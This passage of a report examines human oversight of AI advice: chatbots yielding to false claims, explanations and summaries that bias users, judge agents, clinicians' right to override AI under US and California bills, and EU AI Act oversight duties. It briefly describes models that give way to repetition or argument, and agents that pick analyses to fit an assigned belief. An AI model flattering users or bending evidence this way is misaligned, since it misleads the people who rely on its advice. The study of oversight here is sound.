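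The researchers first repeated each statement up to 50 times in one conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 agreed with three of the 100 statements at the start and 18 by the end. Across all its replies, it agreed 12.3% of the time, the highest rate of any model, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed 0.08% of the time.

They then argued for the false statements, using 33 prompts that ranged from calm disagreement to insults. Most models agreed less often in response to argument than to repetition. ChatGPT 4o agreed in 0.1% of replies. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, instead rose from 1% to 22.2%, although its frequent sarcasm made real agreement hard to identify.

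The team also showed the models their earlier mistakes and asked them to reconsider. Four models, including ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected all of their mistakes, and Llama-3-70B corrected 96%. ChatGPT 3.5 corrected 32%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none, but it had made only four mistakes, which is too few to judge by.

So some models released after GPT-4 could resist false objections and still correct themselves, at least on simple facts. A business case is harder, because a model can defend a weak recommendation without stating anything plainly false. All seven models are much less capable than those in use at the end of 2026.

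Whether a model always defends its answer or always gives way, its replies depend too little on the truth. Suppose a consultant thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommendation is wrong. The table uses invented figures to show how far three checks should change that estimate.

| Check | Supports the recommendation if it is right | Supports it if it is wrong | Chance it is wrong after support | Chance it is wrong after contradiction |
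|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that defends its answer | 95% | 90% | 59% | 75% |
| Chatbot that gives way | 15% | 10% | 50% | 61% |
| Original sales records | 95% | 20% | 24% | 96% |

The 59% comes from Bayes' rule:

P(wrong | defence) = (0.6 × 0.90) / (0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 0.59

The first chatbot nearly always defends its answer, so its defense should lower the consultant's estimate only from 60% to 59%. The second nearly always gives way, so its retreat should raise the estimate only to 61%. Checking the sales records moves it to 24% or 96%, depending on what they show. A chatbot's reply can still be useful if it names a fact the consultant can look up, but the evidence then comes from the source, not from the reply's confidence.

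### Explanations and rejected proposals

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which explanations made it harder for people to spot an AI system's errors, although developers often add them to make it easier. Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 experienced evaluators judge nearly 50 entries to an innovation competition. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw a recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and others saw the same kind of recommendation with a written explanation. Four human experts set the standard for a correct decision.

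Recommendations without explanations brought evaluators closer to the experts, but adding explanations removed this benefit. When the AI recommended rejection, an explanation made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation, and they rejected more entries that the experts would have advanced. Okoone, a technology consultancy, calls the increase substantial but gives no figure. The experts' opinion was also only a proxy for which ideas would succeed.

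People agreed with the AI about 75% of the time, with or without an explanation, compared with 54% among those working alone. An organisation that tracked only the agreement rate would have missed the extra wrong rejections.

The researchers suggest that people give negative information more weight and find rejections easier to justify, especially when the AI has already written the reasons. Whether extra caution is desirable depends on which mistake is irreversible. In child protection, a persuasive case for screening out a report could do lasting harm.

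### Minority views in AI summaries

A leader may never hear an expert's objection if an AI system summarises the experts' opinions first. Suppose nine advisers support an operation and the tenth reports that the target building is now a school. The summary "advisers broadly support the operation" is accurate but omits the fact that should stop the operation. A summary that gives each opinion space in proportion to its support tends to omit such facts.

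The closest evidence is a shopping study at the University of California, San Diego, described in Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. In the study, AI summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5% of cases. Seventy participants read either original reviews or AI summaries. Those who read the originals said they would buy the product 52% of the time, compared with 84% for those who read the summaries.

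One cause the researchers proposed is that language models give more weight to the beginning of a text. If this also happens with expert reports, a summary is more likely to omit an objection in an annex than one on the first page. But the 26.5% is not an estimate of how often summaries lose expert objections, because the researchers used strongly positive or negative product reviews, which differ from a specialist's reasoned dissent. An organisation could measure that rate directly by adding a known objection to sets of past reports, varying its position and counting how often it appears in the summaries. Until then, it would be safer to attach every objection to the summary in the expert's own words.

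### Forethought's proposed conduct for AI advisers

Developers could also change how models give advice. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft text for the documents that specify a model's behaviour. The author calls it exploratory and spent only a couple of days on it.

Under the draft, the AI advises and the user decides. The AI asks for missing context and points out options the user has not named. When a decision is unusually consequential, it asks whether the user should be making it quickly, alone or with the information they have. It may also raise ethical considerations the user did not ask about, if it does so openly. If it disagrees, it states its view, gives a reason and moves on, which is nearly the opposite of the escalation in the BCG study.

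One paper tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on four scenarios. In one, the head of an AI company asks what to do after the safety team finds worrying behaviour in a new model and recommends a pause. The paper's preferred response would question the rumours about competitors, suggest a time-limited pause, ask in advance what evidence would make the company stop, and recommend involving the board and outside auditors. The models mostly gave detailed strategic analysis and rarely questioned how the decision was being made.

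Advice to involve other people addresses a central weakness of private chatbot conversations, because the user may then share a doubt with someone who has other evidence or the power to act. But under the draft, the AI should also hold back when a reframing would frustrate the user. An officer hurrying to approve a strike might be the user most frustrated by a question about process and also the one who most needs it. The draft partly addresses this by giving the AI more reason to speak up as the stakes rise.

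The draft is less useful when the user challenges the AI's own claim. It would be more useful if the AI identified the evidence its answer depends on, directed the user to the original source, and stated what finding would change the recommendation. The AI could also say plainly when it has no new evidence, instead of repeating its argument at greater length.

### Checking claims outside the conversation

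Randazzo and colleagues advise users to learn the persuasive tactics and to check facts outside the chat, much as the Allegheny call workers did. In the brand task, a consultant could recheck the spreadsheet and interviews, or ask a colleague to choose a brand from the same material without seeing GPT-4's answer. The advice is consistent with the arithmetic above, but the BCG study did not test whether following it improved consultants' decisions.

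The researchers also recommend "judge agents", AI systems that criticise the output of other AI systems. A judge agent can read long documents quickly and doesn't get tired of objecting. As with the reviewers at Minab, it helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first system. Two different models may have learned from much the same text, and two copies of one model are identical. The Anthropic experiment raises a similar problem for human teams, since teams that use models with the same preferences may reach conclusions that only look independent.

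Telling the second AI to disagree does not make it independent either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents given opposing prior beliefs often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, partly because they explored many analyses and tended to select ones that fitted their assigned belief. An AI told to object may likewise find something wrong with every recommendation, so an objection alone reveals little. A specific objection, such as "the 2024 figures contradict the second interview", is more useful because a person can check it.

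A second AI system used as a critic is more likely to catch errors the first one missed if it comes from a different developer, works from the original documents, and gives its own answer before seeing the first system's argument. Even then, both systems may misread the same ambiguous interview. An organisation can estimate this risk by giving both systems old cases with known errors and counting the errors both miss. If the first system alone misses about as many, the second adds almost nothing.

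## The right to override AI in hospitals

A nurse who doubts an AI recommendation can examine the patient, which gives better evidence than anything the AI might add to defend its answer. But the nurse might still follow the recommendation, because hospitals can punish staff who override the software, and if the patient comes to harm after an override, a jury may hear that the software was right.

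American legislators have drafted three bills on this problem. The Right to Override Act is a federal bill introduced in October 2025. California's legislature passed the other two in 2026. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the weaker one, AB 1979, and vetoed AB 2575, which would have barred retaliation.

### Between the patient and the employer

Hospitals call their advisory AI a clinical decision support system. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), an analysis of an early version of AB 2575, cites a 2023 survey in which 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their patient-record software. The models forecast the course of a patient's illness and recommend treatments. The California Nurses Association, a union, says such tools also score how sick patients are, prompt staff to discharge them and set nurses'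 workloads.

A correct override can look wasteful afterwards because it prevented the event that would have justified it. In a hypothetical case, the software rates a patient as low risk and suggests discharge, but the nurse finds the patient pale and confused. If the nurse keeps the patient in and nothing happens, the hospital's records show an occupied bed and a departure from the recommendation. If the nurse agrees to the discharge and the patient dies at home, the nurse may have to explain to a licensing board why the confusion went unreported.

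Liz Ortega, the California Assembly member who wrote AB 2575, told Capitol Weekly that health workers' bosses expected them to follow the AI's output. If it was wrong, Ortega said, workers could take the blame for following it or risk retaliation for overriding it. Software already rates some health workers' performance. In *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026), Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the health company Kaiser Permanente, says that having a hoarse voice causes problems with a tool that scores empathy.

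The evidence that employers punish overrides is mostly testimony of this kind. Nurses may also hesitate to override because they fear being sued or being wrong about the patient, and a ban on retaliation would help with neither fear.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

Protection from an employer only helps a clinician who has noticed that something is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors, chosen at random, received the original recommendations, and the other half received a set in which the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six.

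Doctors given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given altered ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover all six cases, only three of which had altered recommendations. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the altered cases was about 23 points. The trial was small and used written cases. Doctors on a ward might catch more errors because they can examine the patient, or fewer at the end of a long shift.

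The California State Assembly's analysis describes a 2023 experiment that measured both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice. Clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease from chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without AI, 76–78% with a carefully designed model and 62% with a systematically biased one. Explaining how the model reached its output did not solve the problem.

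These figures allow a rough estimate of when such a system is worth having. The good model added about 4 points and the biased one took away 11. If a share *p* of the advice comes from a model as bad as the second, the average effect is

4 × (1 − *p*) − 11 × *p*

which is zero when *p* = 4/15, or about 27%. On these numbers, AI advice improves diagnosis overall unless more than about a quarter of it is that bad. A hospital that doesn't test its systems has no way of knowing which side of that line it is on.

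Nobody had threatened the doctors in either experiment, and they were free to reject every recommendation, so a legal right to override would have changed nothing for them.

Clinicians are well placed to catch some errors, though. The Assembly's analysis describes a hospital that trained models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating people with asthma as outpatients because they died of pneumonia less often than other patients in the data. Their death rate was lower because hospitals gave them extra care. The correlation was real, but following the recommendation could have killed people. A doctor who knows how hospitals treat asthma patients has a reason to object that is missing from the model's output.

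### How mock jurors judged doctors who disagreed with an AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants considered both whether the care was standard and whether the doctor had followed the AI.

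When the AI recommended standard care, a doctor who accepted the advice was safer from blame than one who rejected it. When it recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice in favour of standard care gave no similar protection. The most exposed doctor is therefore one who sees that a patient is unusual and rejects a standard recommendation, because that doctor departs from both the AI's advice and standard care. An override may matter most for such a patient.

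Radiologists face a related risk. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 adults read about a radiologist sued for missing a finding on a scan.

| Missed finding | Sided with the patient, no AI used | AI also missed it | AI had found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

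The radiologist made the same mistake in every column. Disagreeing with an AI that was right made the radiologist look clearly worse, but the radiologist looked little better when the AI had made the same mistake.

Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages from these studies won't carry over to a courtroom. But real trials, like the studies, start from a harmed patient. Patients saved by an override have no reason to sue, so juries rarely see the cases in which the doctor was right to disagree. A doctor who thinks about lawsuits could reasonably order the extra scan or accept the standard dose against their own judgment.

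### Three legal texts compared

The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997) is the most detailed of the three. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The table uses the final wording of the two California bills, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) and *AB 1979* (2026).

| | Right to Override Act | AB 2575 | AB 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
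| Status | Introduced October 2025 | Vetoed 30 September 2026 | Signed 30 September 2026, in force 1 January 2027 |
| Who may override | Licensed, registered or certified health professionals | Workers providing direct patient care | Licensed providers keep "independent professional judgment"; no explicit right to override |
| Retaliation barred | Any adverse employment action because of an override; retaliation for complaints | Retaliation "based solely on" overriding or relying on the system | None |
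| Disclosure to staff | The employer's AI policy, the presence of AI and the right to override, plus training | None | None |
| Enforced by | Departments of Health and Labor; private lawsuits | State Labor Commissioner | Professional licensing boards |
| Remedy | Fines, damages, reinstatement | Temporary relief, citations, civil penalties | Professional discipline; injunctions against unlicensed practice |

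The federal bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the system's output. Clinicians may override the system if they judge, at the time, that doing so is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law, including civil rights law. The words "at the time" tie the right to what the clinician knew when deciding rather than to how the patient fared.

The mention of civil rights has a practical basis. The Assembly's analysis describes a tool that estimated a woman's chance of safely having a vaginal birth after a caesarean. The tool gave Black and Latino women lower chances than similar white women, so doctors performed more caesareans on them.

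Unlike AB 2575, which was limited to direct care, the federal bill also covers health plan employees who decide whether to pay for treatment. These employees never see the patient, but their refusal to pay can delay an operation.

AB 1979 is looser. It requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider can still exercise independent judgment when an AI system informs care, but it doesn't define those steps. A hospital might argue that a "reject" button is enough, even if the nurse has forty other patients and a manager who counts the rejections.

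The law's second, firmer rule is that AI may not independently perform a clinical function that legally requires a licence, or direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The Chinese-language newspaper World Journal gives prescribing and ordering tests as examples. It is unclear whether this bans anything hospitals do now, and neither the author's office nor the nurses' union offered an example when the Mercury News asked. A health workers' union did file complaints against Kaiser in July, alleging that an algorithm recommended levels of mental health care without a licensed clinician's supervision. Kaiser says its clinicians make the care decisions.

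The federal list of forbidden retaliation includes dismissal, a worse work schedule, a poor performance review and the loss of admitting privileges, which let an outside doctor treat patients in a hospital. The protections cover people who complain to their employer or a government agency, testify, or merely discuss a possible violation with a co-worker, which is how many objections begin.

Under a shorter clause in AB 2575, workers would still have had to follow their employer's written policies, except any that required them to accept an AI output or forbade them to override it. Without this exception, a hospital could have banned overrides and then punished nurses for breaking the ban.

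AB 1979 does not prohibit retaliation. California's general whistleblower laws may help a nurse who reports unsafe care, but they are better suited to reports than to bedside decisions.

The federal bill would require employers to tell clinicians where AI is used and to train them in its limits, its likely biases and how to override it. Each employer would also need an AI committee that meets every quarter and has at least as many ordinary staff as managers.

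The bill would also bar employers from sharing data on how often a named clinician, or an identifiable group, departed from the system's recommendations. Employers could still use the data to study the system's own performance, which is a better use because no one can tell from an override rate alone whether staff are careless or the system is poor. But the bill doesn't restrict collecting the data, or specify whether showing the log to a nurse's manager counts as sharing. It also lifts the restriction in malpractice cases, so a record of disagreement with the AI could still reach jurors, the people most likely to hold it against the doctor.

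The California Legislature weakened the disclosure duties in AB 2575 and then removed them. The April version required hospitals to give staff information about each AI system, including a notice that staff could override it. By June, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), staff would have had to ask for information, which would have included a list of the systems in use and summaries of each one's purpose, known risks, training data and testing. The final version dropped this requirement too, although GovBuddy's summary still describes disclosures.

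Another new law, SB 503, partly fills the gap. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, it will require developers to document intended uses, foreseeable risks, training data and performance. The documents go to the hospital, but the guide mentions no duty to pass them on to the nurse.

Under the federal bill, the Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the rules on overrides, and the Department of Labor would enforce those on retaliation. Fines for retaliation would reach $76,987 per violation and $769,870 for repeat violations. Workers could sue for up to three times their losses. They could also win fixed damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for punishment over an override, or up to $100,000 for retaliation against a whistleblower. A judge could return them to their job while the case was pending, so they wouldn't have to wait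 for a ruling to be paid again.

AB 2575 left enforcement to the Labor Commissioner, who could have investigated, ordered temporary relief, issued citations and gone to court. It did not give workers their own right to sue.

AB 1979 places its main duty on institutions, but its enforcement provisions mostly concern individuals. The state's medical boards have jurisdiction over a physician who violates it, and licensing boards can seek an injunction where a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Neither provision clearly applies to a hospital that pressures its nurses to follow the software. The law leaves other existing powers intact, so a regulator may be able to act under those, but a nurse could not learn from the text whom to call. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records a neutral position on the July version of the bill.

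### Why Newsom vetoed AB 2575

According to Holland & Knight, Governor Newsom objected in his veto message that the "solely based on" standard of proof was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

The first reason is persuasive, but it supports a stronger bill. Employers rarely punish anyone for only one reason. A hospital that dismissed a nurse after an override could also cite a late arrival, and the override would no longer be the sole ground. For complaints to the Labor Department, the federal bill uses the burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. Under that law, workers need to show only that the protected act contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without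 the protected act.

The drafters had tried to meet the second objection. The final text required the commissioner to decide why the employer had acted, but not whether the worker had met the standard of care. In practice, the two questions are hard to separate. If a hospital says it dismissed a nurse for endangering a patient, the commissioner can't easily judge whether to believe it without knowing whether the nurse did endanger the patient. A later bill could let the commissioner take advice from a licensing board or a panel of clinicians. The federal bill has the same weakness, because it gives retaliation cases to the Department of Labor.

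The legislature could also have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but the Assembly had approved the final text by 51 votes to 16, three votes short of two-thirds of its 80 seats. An earlier bill on health technology and workers' rights, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 858* (2022), was also vetoed.

### Unions, hospitals and developers

The California Nurses Association sponsored both bills. Its president, Sandy Reding, calls nurses "the last line of defense" in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* and says they catch errors every day that would otherwise reach patients. The union also has an interest in protecting jobs. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, said AB 2575 would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". That interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong, but the campaign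 tended not to distinguish rules that protect nurses' jobs from rules that protect their judgment.

Hospitals fought AB 2575 but accepted AB 1979. The state's hospital association and its medical association, which represents 50,000 doctors, both ended up neutral on AB 1979. According to World Journal, the medical association opposed the bill as too broad until its author narrowed the wording.

The coalition against AB 2575 included hospitals, doctors, health plans and makers of medical devices. California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), an August letter to state senators, argued that the bill would let a worker override a system without review or supervision, and would expose a hospital to liability for correcting a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. It also objected that the disclosure rules were written as if every tool were a modern AI model, and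 would burden hospitals that ran older software.

The technology groups TechNet and Connected Health Initiative objected to an early version because its definition might cover note-taking and scheduling software. The final definition excluded appointments, reminders and payments.

Cost was a reasonable complaint about the early version. The University of California estimated that complying would cost it about $30 million a year, mainly to get data from the companies that supply its systems. Enforcing the ban on retaliation would have cost the Labor Commissioner a little over $300,000 a year. Once the disclosure duties were gone, the dispute was mostly about who controls clinical judgment and who pays when it fails.

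### When the AI is right and the clinician is wrong

The hospitals' safety argument deserves an answer, because clinicians do override correct advice. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, and 900 are right. Staff override 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and 90 of the 900 right ones. They are clearly better than chance at spotting errors, but 90 of their 150 overrides, or 60%, are mistakes.

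Whether overrides help patients depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The 60 good overrides outweigh the 90 bad ones only if following a wrong recommendation does more than one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That condition is easily met when the recommendation is to amputate, since a mistaken override usually causes some delay and a wrong amputation is permanent. The opposite is true when the system warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because a wrong warning may lead to unnecessary antibiotics, but if a nurse dismisses a correct one, the patient may die.

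None of the three texts distinguishes an override that stops an irreversible action from one that withholds urgent treatment. A hospital could make the distinction itself by requiring a second clinician to see the patient within minutes whenever someone dismisses an alarm that calls for urgent treatment. AB 2575 would probably have allowed such a rule, because it kept the duty to follow written procedures. It might not have allowed a rule that required a manager's permission, since that could amount to an order not to override.

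The bill's final text protected a worker from punishment based solely on the override. A nurse who ignored a warning without examining the patient could still have faced discipline for poor care, a malpractice suit or the loss of a licence. California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)* makes the protection sound broader, describing the bill as barring adverse action against a worker "even when a patient is harmed". The hospitals would have had more reason for concern if the commissioner had treated every such case as disguised retaliation, but nobody can know whether the office would have done so.

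### Why AB 2575 also protected reliance

The bill protected health workers whether they followed the system's recommendation or rejected it. According to the Assembly's analysis, Ortega was concerned that workers also face professional and legal blame when they follow a recommendation that fails.

Protecting only overrides would have created a new bias toward rejecting recommendations. A nurse who was unsure about a recommendation might have rejected good advice because only rejecting it was legally protected. With both choices protected, the decision should depend more on the patient's condition and less on how the employer might react.

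Protecting workers equally whether they follow or override the AI risks shielding those who accept its output out of automation bias. The text limited protection to workers "using their professional judgment", so a nurse who accepted every output without reading it would have had a weak claim. But this would be hard to prove, because the record contains the same click whether or not the nurse considered the output.

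The bill's liability clause addressed the same problem for companies. Suppose a system recommends ten times the proper dose, a nurse gives it and the patient dies. If the family sues, the developer may argue that the nurse's failure to override was a superseding cause, a later event that ends the developer's responsibility. AB 2575 would have barred that defence for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. They could still have argued that the nurse shared the fault, or could have shown that they had given clear warnings about the system's limits.

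California law already stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm by itself. The vetoed clause would also have stopped them from shifting all responsibility to the person in the loop. Without that clause, a hospital or developer can still try to use a nurse's formal power to refuse as a complete defence, even if the nurse had only a few seconds to decide and no information about how the system worked.

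One protection for staff did pass. From July 2027, SB 947 bars employers in every industry from disciplining or dismissing anyone based on software output alone. A person must support the decision with other evidence, such as a supervisor's review. If a hospital's software flagged a nurse for too many overrides, the hospital would therefore need to look at what the nurse had done before disciplining the nurse, though a supervisor who dislikes overrides could supply the extra evidence.

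## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on the company that makes an AI system as well as the organisation that uses it, whereas the American bills on overriding AI in hospitals deal with clinicians and their employers. Article 14 requires the company to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the organisation to appoint suitable people to do so. In July 2026 the EU postponed both articles, and neither will apply before December 2027.

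### What the maker must build in

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and border control. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

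Annex III includes police software that assesses someone's risk of becoming a crime victim, which describes VioGén well. But VioGén's earlier versions used a fixed formula, and the Act may not count such a formula as AI. For example, Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the German credit score SCHUFA meets the Act's definition of AI.

The maker, or "provider" in the Act, can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the organisation using it (the "deployer"), or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, the overseer must be able to:

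- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or halt it with a stop button or similar procedure

The provider has to enable all this only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

The stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". That is easy to picture for a lift. Software that ranks benefit claims has no moving parts, and stopping it can do harm if nobody is ready to handle the claims by hand. A safe state would then have to include staff who can still decide without the software. (The next section covers the theory of shutdown.)

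To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, Article 14 is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as mere notification, which a warning on the login screen could satisfy. They argue that because the article requires *effective* oversight, providers should have to take measures that reduce the bias. The Pakistani doctors who diagnosed cases with ChatGPT's help had all taken a course on using AI, but wrong advice still lowered their scores, so a warning alone would probably achieve little.

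### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which described the Polish job centres, explains two ways to organise such a check. The second person can review the first person's decision, or both can judge in parallel without knowing each other's answer, which keeps the first judgment from biasing the second. The word "separately" suggests the parallel method, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly prohibit showing the second person the first one's answer.

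Suppose a system wrongly matches 100 people in a year, and a trained checker wrongly confirms 20% of those matches. One checker would let 20 errors through, and two checkers whose mistakes were independent would let through 4. But the software picked these people because they resemble someone on the list, so if one checker wrongly confirms a match, the other is likely to do the same. Two checkers would therefore probably let through between 4 and 20 errors.

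The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exception could remove the second checker where an error does the most damage.

People still have some protection when police search for them in recorded footage. Officers generally need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority to look for a particular suspect, and must get it within 48 hours at the latest. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match.

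### The deployer's duties

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when a system in Annex III helps make decisions about them.

If a deployer has reason to consider that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This duty falls on the organisation, so an individual overseer who suspects a fault has to persuade someone to suspend use.

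Laux and Ruschemeier point out that only the provider has an explicit duty concerning automation bias. Yet the bias arises where people use the system, and depends partly on their workload, training and accountability, all of which the deployer controls. They argue that Article 26 should imply a similar duty for deployers, because an overseer who knows nothing about automation bias can hardly have the necessary training.

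A provider could narrow the gap through its instructions. If these limited each reviewer to forty cases a day, the deployer would have to take appropriate measures to comply. But Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources, so the deployer might dispute a limit on staff workloads. A provider competing for customers also has little reason to include one.

### What applies in December 2026

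The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the dates for high-risk systems.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
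| Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The delay is 16 months for Annex III and a year for products. The EU attributed it to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready. It also softened a duty that already applied. Organisations had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now need only take measures to support such learning.

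Systems released before the deadline are largely exempt from Article 14. If a bank installs credit-scoring software in November 2027, the article will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Companies therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns afterwards, even ones that would improve oversight. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear.

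### The military exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). If a European army used a system like Maven to choose targets, Article 14 would not entitle its analysts to a stop button or require its commanders to appoint competent overseers. The strike at Minab and the false report on the Chinese ship both fall under this exclusion.

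The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so software that an intelligence service shares with an ordinary police force remains subject to the Act when the police use it. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that the difficulty of separating national security from public security will create legal uncertainty. Preventing a terrorist attack, for example, could plausibly count as either.

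### A recommendation to refuse emergency aid

In an invented case set in 2031, after all these dates have passed, a man who depends on an electric oxygen machine asks his city for emergency money to pay his power bill. The city's AI system recommends refusing because last year's tax data show a good salary, but he has since lost his job. If the city refuses and the power company cuts him off, he could die.

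The provider might first try to avoid the high-risk rules. Article 6 exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including certain systems that support a human assessment, and providers judge for themselves whether they qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier call this a gap, since people can over-rely on supporting software too. The exemption would not apply here, because an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. The Commission's draft guidance also supports treating the system as high-risk. According to The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the guidance focuses on a system's actual influence on employment decisions, so having a person formally decide is not enough to avoid the high-risk rules.

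Several duties would therefore help the man. The provider must enable the caseworker to reject the recommendation and to understand the system's limits, which should include its reliance on old income data. The city must give the caseworker enough training and authority to do both, and must tell the man that it uses the system. If the same fault affects many people who recently lost their jobs, the city may have to suspend the system.

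The caseworker's objection could still fail at any of the four points described in the first section. With 60 applications in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the caseworker has seven and a half minutes for each and may never look beyond the salary. A caseworker who notices the problem may still accept the refusal because a manager counts rejected recommendations. The caseworker may write "lost his job in March" in a comment field, but neither article requires the city to have a way for that comment to reach someone who can suspend the system. Managers' duty is triggered when they have "reason to consider" that there is a risk, and they may not have one if they never see the comment. A supervisor who does read it can restore the refusal without writing down why.

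Fines might not change the city's behaviour either, because each member state decides how far public authorities can be fined under the Act.

The man may also have a remedy under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already applies in 2026 and generally protects people from important decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain, the EU's highest court asked whether a lender's decision rested decisively on an automated credit score, even though a person could have decided otherwise. A city whose caseworkers nearly always follow the software could have the same problem. But a court case would take far longer than the man can go without power.

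### Mistaken assumptions about overseers

The EDPS paper explains why overseers often do not use powers like those in Article 14. One mistaken assumption is that overseers have the authority to decide. They may fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct, or feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data. Another is that they have the means to intervene. The screen may show too little information for them to notice an error, or the controls may be too slow for them to correct it in time.

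The paper also questions whether overseers' aims always fit their role. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees approved notices without checking them properly. Like the caseworker in the invented case, they could stop a wrong notice, but their targets rewarded them for approving it.

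The EU's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals who oversaw AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair system than from an unfair one, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The legal power to disregard an output would have done little to help the applicants, because the overseers didn't want to use it.

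Oversight can also become an excuse for selling a poor system. According to the EDPS, IBM relied on cancer doctors to catch errors made by its Watson for Oncology software, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations. The underlying difficulty, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983, is that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly.

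The EDPS chose its examples to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often oversight fails. The paper also doesn't reject oversight. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, responds to the criticism with specific measures, including a maximum workload per shift, a second reviewer for high-stakes decisions, and a set procedure for resolving disagreements between a person and a highly confident system. Overseers should also be able to halt the whole system "without risk of reprisal". If the invented city had adopted these measures, the caseworker would have had more time and a place to send the objection. But the checklist is voluntary and does not test legal compliance.

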